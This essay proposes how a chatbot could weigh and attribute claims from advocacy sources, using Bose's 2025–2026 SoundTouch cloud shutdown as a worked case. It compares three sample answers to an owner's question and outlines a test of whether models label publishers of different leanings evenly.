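The chatbot would start by splitting a source's account into separate claims. Suppose an entry contains the sentence "In March the manufacturer quietly crippled its thermostats to sell a newer model, as it usually does." This makes five claims:

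- the manufacturer removed a feature in March
- its release notes didn't mention the change
- it wanted to sell a newer model
- it often does this
- the change was bad enough to count as crippling

The entry could be right about the missing feature and wrong about everything else, so the chatbot would treat each claim according to its type.

| Type of claim | What an advocacy source can support alone | What needs the underlying source | What the answer must attribute |
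|---|---|---|---|
| An event happened | A specific event, if the entry gives a date and evidence | Serious or surprising accusations | The report, until the company or someone independent confirms it |
| What a document says | That the document exists, and its general subject | Quotations, figures, legal findings and claims that the document omits something | The document's author and, separately, the advocate's interpretation |
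| How common something is | That it happened at least as often as the entry documents | Any rate, ranking or "most", which needs a count of all cases | Estimates, with the method behind them |
| Why someone did it | What the advocate believes | Internal records, testimony or a court's finding | Every unproven motive, including the one the company gives |
| Whether it was wrong | What the advocate thinks | The law or ruling, if the claim is that it was illegal | Every moral judgment |

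The row on frequency is strict because selective reporting can make a count useless, though it does little to weaken a report of one event. In a letter about connected devices, the Consumer Federation of America (2024), an association of consumer groups, wrote that "in most cases" buyers end up with electronic waste that the right software could keep working. Nearby notes cite company notices about discontinued Arlo and Dropcam cameras and an article about Spotify's Car Thing. Examples like these can show that companies abandon working devices, but supporting "most" would require listing all the connected devices that lost support and finding out what happened to them.

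Next, the chatbot would open the underlying sources that the table calls for, look for the company's account and check whether anything has changed since. It would state confirmed facts plainly and link to the underlying source, much as Wikipedia's editors do with uncontested facts. If a claim still depended on the advocate, it would name the advocate and its interest in the same sentence.

A claim is worth checking more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. A wrong date for a thermostat update matters little, but a false accusation of fraud could hurt both the accused company and a reader who acts on it.

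### Bose and its SoundTouch speakers

In October 2025, Bose planned to end cloud support for its SoundTouch speakers on 18 February 2026, shutting down the servers they contacted over the internet for some functions. Bose launched the range in 2013 at prices from $399 to $1,500, according to It's FOSS's *Bose SoundTouch End of Life Gets Less Painful With Public API Release*. In January 2026, after owners complained, Bose postponed the shutdown to 6 May and kept more functions. It also published documentation for the speakers' API, the set of commands that other software can use to control them.

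What Hi-Fi?'s *Bose is making its SoundTouch smart speakers dumb* and Android Central's *Every smart home brand should be watching how Bose is sunsetting SoundTouch* describe Bose's original plan for SoundTouch. Bose's updated notice (2026) lists what works now.

| Function | October 2025 plan | Since 6 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth, AUX and HDMI, on models that have them | Would keep working | Work |
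| Streaming from Spotify | Would stop | Works through Spotify Connect |
| Playing on several speakers at once | Would stop | Works |
| Bose's SoundTouch app | Would shut down | Works on the home network, but can't play music services |
| Security updates | Would end | Ended |

Bose announced the losses, so a chatbot doesn't need a campaign wiki to establish them. The preset buttons, which recall a saved station or playlist, are the difficult point. Bose lists them among the functions that no longer work, but adds further down that some existing presets may continue to work. In the repair guide *You didn’t break it. Bose did. Here’s the fix* (2026), one owner reports that the buttons on a SoundTouch 20 stopped working on 6 May. The chatbot should report both of Bose's statements and treat the owner's experience as one case.

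The guide also reports that the Consumer Rights Wiki considers the shutdown a clear example of "undisclosed cloud dependency". This is a second-hand description, so a chatbot should open the wiki's article before quoting it. Checking whether the dependency was undisclosed would require the manuals, packaging and product pages that buyers saw. Bose's developer documentation from 2016, which few buyers would have read, mentions a cloud account but doesn't explain that the preset buttons depend on Bose's servers.

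Bose's release of the API is also easy to overstate. It's FOSS, which covers open-source software, points out that Bose published a 31-page specification but no source code, under a licence that it can revoke. Yet Bose's notice is headed "Open-source options for the community", and an announcement on the Consumer Rights Wiki's *Main Page* (2026) refers to Bose "open-sourcing" the API. The campaigners' mistake favours the company, and probably comes from loose wording.

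The interface wasn't new either, since Bose first issued documentation for it in December 2014. The guide's author thinks the 2026 release changed little beyond the version number. But the February 2016 version has only 16 pages, so a chatbot should compare it with the 2026 release before repeating that claim.

The specification may also be less useful to owners than it sounds. *Documentation for controlling and preserving Bose SoundTouch devices*, which accompanies replacement software, explains that Bose's specification has no command for saving a preset, although It's FOSS suggests that developers can now build preset systems. The replacement software relies on a command that outside developers had documented. In 2016, Bose called presets "a core part of the SoundTouch ecosystem". This is better evidence of the feature's importance than a campaigner's opinion, because Bose had no reason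 to exaggerate the importance of a feature it would later remove.

The sources disagree most about motives. Bose says it could no longer sustain the servers for such old products, while It's FOSS writes that the original plan looked like "planned obsolescence", meant to push people towards newer speakers. The explanations for the delay also differ. Bose said it wanted to give users more time to adjust, according to heise online's *Bose speakers*, while Android Central credits "collective outrage". Both could be true, and the timing suggests the complaints mattered, but a chatbot should attribute each explanation.

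A citation should be just as careful with claims about how owners feel. SoundGuys reports that the shutdown reinforced a growing concern for "many users" and quotes owners from a Reddit thread. Those comments show that some owners now hesitate to buy from Bose, but not how many.

Independent reporters didn't use neutral wording either. The titles of heise online's *From smart to dumb* and TechRadar's *Bose shows Sonos and Spotify how it's done* convey opposite judgments, partly because TechRadar was writing after Bose had softened the plan. In its English article, heise online describes Bose as "working to downplay the impact". A chatbot that copied "downplay" would accuse Bose of hiding the damage when the company was reducing it.

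### Three answers to the same question

Suppose an owner asks whether Bose disabled its SoundTouch speakers. This answer adopts the wiki's framing, as the repair guide describes it:

> Bose sold SoundTouch speakers without disclosing that they depended on cloud servers, then shut the servers down on 6 May 2026. Owners lost functions they had paid for, which was a clear case of anti-consumer behaviour.

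The date is right, and owners did lose functions. But the chatbot states "undisclosed" as fact without checking what Bose told buyers, and it presents a campaigner's judgment as its own. It also leaves out which functions remain, so someone might throw away a speaker that still plays music.

This answer dismisses the wiki as biased:

> No. That accusation comes from activist websites biased against manufacturers. SoundTouch speakers still work over Bluetooth, AirPlay and Spotify Connect, and Bose has released open-source options for developers.

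This answer is less accurate, though it may sound more cautious. Bose's own notice lists several functions that the speakers lost, and the wiki's bias is no evidence to the contrary. The answer also repeats Bose's misleading phrase about open source, which replaces the wiki's framing with the company's.

A calibrated answer might be:

> Bose's SoundTouch speakers still work in part. Bose shut down their servers on 6 May 2026, but they can still play music over Bluetooth, AirPlay, Spotify Connect or a cable, depending on the model. The app no longer plays music services, Alexa commands have stopped working, and security updates have ended. Bose lists the preset buttons as no longer working, but also says that some saved presets may survive. It says it could no longer sustain the servers, and it offered owners a 25% discount code. According to one owner's repair guide, the Consumer Rights Wiki,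 whose publisher campaigns for right-to-repair laws, objects that Bose never disclosed that the speakers depended on its servers. The original manuals and packaging would help settle whether it did.

This answer states the losses plainly because Bose has confirmed them. It attributes the explanation to Bose and the objection to the wiki, so the owner can judge whether Bose behaved badly. It mentions the repair guide because the chatbot has only the guide's description of the wiki's view. If the chatbot read the wiki's article, it could cite it directly. If the owner had asked only whether Bluetooth still works, one sentence and a link to Bose's notice would have been enough.

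### When the evidence is thin

Sometimes the advocate is the only source. Consumer Rights Wiki's unfinished entry *Bose QuietComfort Sleepbuds doesn't allow purchasing new case* reports that Bose won't sell a replacement case for some earbuds, and that the earbuds reject a second-hand case because the serial numbers differ. The entry relies on two Reddit threads and a Bose product page. It has "Sleepbuds" in the title and "earbuds" in the text, so it isn't clear which product it covers. The section for Bose's response contains only the template's instructions.

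A chatbot could still tell a buyer that Reddit users cited on a campaign-run wiki have reported this problem, but it shouldn't repeat the entry's phrase "many consumers". It could also suggest asking Bose whether a case is available. The entry offers weak evidence. If it had included photographs of the error message and a written refusal from Bose, the chatbot could have reported the problem much more confidently, even though no newspaper had covered the story.

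A dead link doesn't show that a claim was false, since companies often reorganise their websites. The chatbot should look for an archived copy. According to the Consumer Rights Wiki, its contributors started a project called "Archive everything" in December 2025 to preserve the pages they cite. A copy in an independent archive is nearly as good as the original if the archive hasn't altered it. The wiki recommended archive.today in January 2026 but no longer listed it in May. Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted that archive for altering copies. If no copy exists, the chatbot can say that the wiki quotes a notice that is no longer online.

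A working link can be more misleading than a dead one if the page has changed since it was cited. Bose updated its support page on 6 May to describe what works now, so a citation to that page for the October plan may lead to different text. Citing a dated archived copy would avoid this problem.

In other cases, the company's reply is the only evidence against the wiki. It deserves weight on subjects the company is well placed to know about. Bose knows what it offered its customers, including the discount code that What Hi-Fi? at first missed. The headline of the magazine's original article still says Bose is refusing to compensate customers, so a chatbot that finds only that article could repeat the error. The owner can judge whether a discount on another product counts as compensation.

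A company's account of its motives is harder to check, so a chatbot should attribute it to the company. It should also read the company's reply before judging it weak. Dated release notes from the manufacturer showing that the thermostat still has the feature could outweigh the wiki's entry. If the company only denies the claim, a brief mention is enough.

The wiki may also be out of date. Its contributors updated the Bose article before Rossmann covered the API's release, according to the wiki's manager. In March 2026 they launched a project for regular upkeep. But copies on other sites don't update automatically. One copy of the wiki's main page, from January 2026, shows 998 articles, about 300 fewer than the wiki had by May. The earbuds entry is at the wiki's former address, so a newer version may exist elsewhere. The chatbot should prefer the current site, search for later news, and date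 the claim if it finds none, for example with "as of January 2026".

### Company pages and fact sheets

The same table applies to a company's help page. Bose's notice is strong evidence for the functions Bose admits removing, but it contradicts itself about presets. Its "open-source" heading describes a licence, so a chatbot should read the licence before repeating the term. The chatbot should attribute the reason for the shutdown to Bose, and it can leave out the promotional statement that Bose remains committed to new listening experiences. The notice doesn't mention the discount code, which shows that a help page can omit facts even when they favour the company.

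A trade association's fact sheet needs the same treatment. Suppose an electronics association writes that most connected devices receive updates for at least ten years. Like the Consumer Federation of America's "in most cases", this claim requires a count of all the relevant devices. The association could have better data, since its members know when they ended support, but members that end support early may not have answered its survey. The chatbot should find out which devices the association counted and how many members replied. If it can't, it should attribute the claim to the association.

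### Objections to naming the advocate

Naming an advocate could make readers doubt a true claim, but there is little direct evidence about how often this would happen in a chatbot's answers. The labels in Aslett and colleagues' trial of NewsGuard's extension had no measurable effect on average belief in false claims, but they were icons beside links, and a phrase in the answer itself is harder to overlook.

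The proposal limits this risk by dropping the label after the chatbot confirms the claim elsewhere. When a label is necessary, it should describe the publisher's interest ("whose publisher campaigns for right-to-repair laws") rather than judge the source ("biased activist site").

Labels may also fail to make readers cautious enough. Readers who learn that campaigners run the wiki may still not wonder what it left out, like the overly trusting players in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game. If the chatbot knows about a refund that the entry omits, it should mention the refund rather than rely on the label.

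Attribution makes answers longer. The calibrated specimen has about 120 words, compared with 33 for the one that adopts the wiki's framing. But describing the wiki's publisher takes only six words. Most of the extra length comes from listing what still works and what doesn't, which the owner would probably want to know. A chatbot can save space by leaving out motives and judgments the user didn't ask about.

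Requiring a company's reply beside every campaigner's claim also risks false balance, because companies could make well-documented facts look doubtful just by denying them. The table doesn't require equal space, or even two sides. An answer that "critics say SoundTouch lost its Alexa commands, while Bose maintains that the speakers still work" would wrongly suggest that the loss is disputed, when Bose itself lists it. The dispute is over whether Bose told buyers that the speakers depended on its servers, so the answer should describe that question as disputed.

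The most serious objection is that a model could label one side more than the other. It might describe a repair group as campaigners but quote a business-funded group as experts, or do the reverse with groups it associates with different politics. It could also choose harsher verbs for one side. Consumer Action Taskforce tells contributors to prefer "stated" to "claimed" where "claimed" would sound negative, and a chatbot could follow this rule for everyone. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that written instructions may not be enough. NewsGuard's election audit can't show whether labelling was uneven, because the chatbots almost never labelled a site, so a separate test would have to measure this.

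### A test of equal treatment

Researchers could start with 400 events they have verified from court filings, company notices or product tests. They would write a short, neutral entry about each event and present it under four invented publishers: a progressive campaign group, a conservative one, a company and a local newspaper. Each publisher would have a short page describing its mission and funding. The model would answer a question about each event once for each publisher, in separate conversations.

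Because the text would be identical, any consistent difference between the answers would come from the publisher. Invented publishers also have no past record. A model might have good reason to trust one real group more than another, so treating them unequally wouldn't necessarily be unfair.

For half of the events, the model would also receive an underlying document that confirms the entry. It should then state the fact plainly and cite the document. For the other half, it should name the publisher and its interest. This would reveal both missing labels and unnecessary ones. The researchers would calculate three scores:

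accuracy = answers that report the event correctly ÷ all answers

attribution = answers with the right attribution ÷ all answers

treatment gap = share of answers that label one publisher as an interested party − share that label another

They would calculate the treatment gap for each pair of publishers. They would compare the other three with the newspaper because it has no declared interest in the events.

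With 400 answers per publisher, a treatment gap of about 7 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance, by the same calculation as for the training experiment. A smaller gap would probably be enough, because the same events appear under every publisher.

The scores should be read together, because a bad model could do well on any one of them. A model would have a treatment gap of zero if it never labelled any source, or if it called every source biased. A model that repeated everything it read would score perfectly on accuracy for true events. The researchers should therefore add about 100 false events, some with documents that contradict the entry, and check whether the model still repeats them.

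A program would replace the publishers' names and descriptions with codes before people graded the answers, so that the graders' politics had less influence. The graders would also note whether the model added a motive or a loaded word that the entry didn't contain.

Neutral entries about invented publishers are unlike most of what a chatbot finds on the web. A second part of the test should therefore use real entries, such as a consumer wiki's account of a lost feature, a free-market group's account of a harmful regulation and a company's notice of a recall. The researchers would choose true claims that are equally specific, equally well documented and about equally well covered elsewhere. These matches would be imperfect, so a gap in how the model treats the entries would be weaker evidence of unfairness. But this part could show whether a model that treats invented publishers equally also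 treats real ones equally when the entries contain familiar names and the campaigns' own vocabulary.
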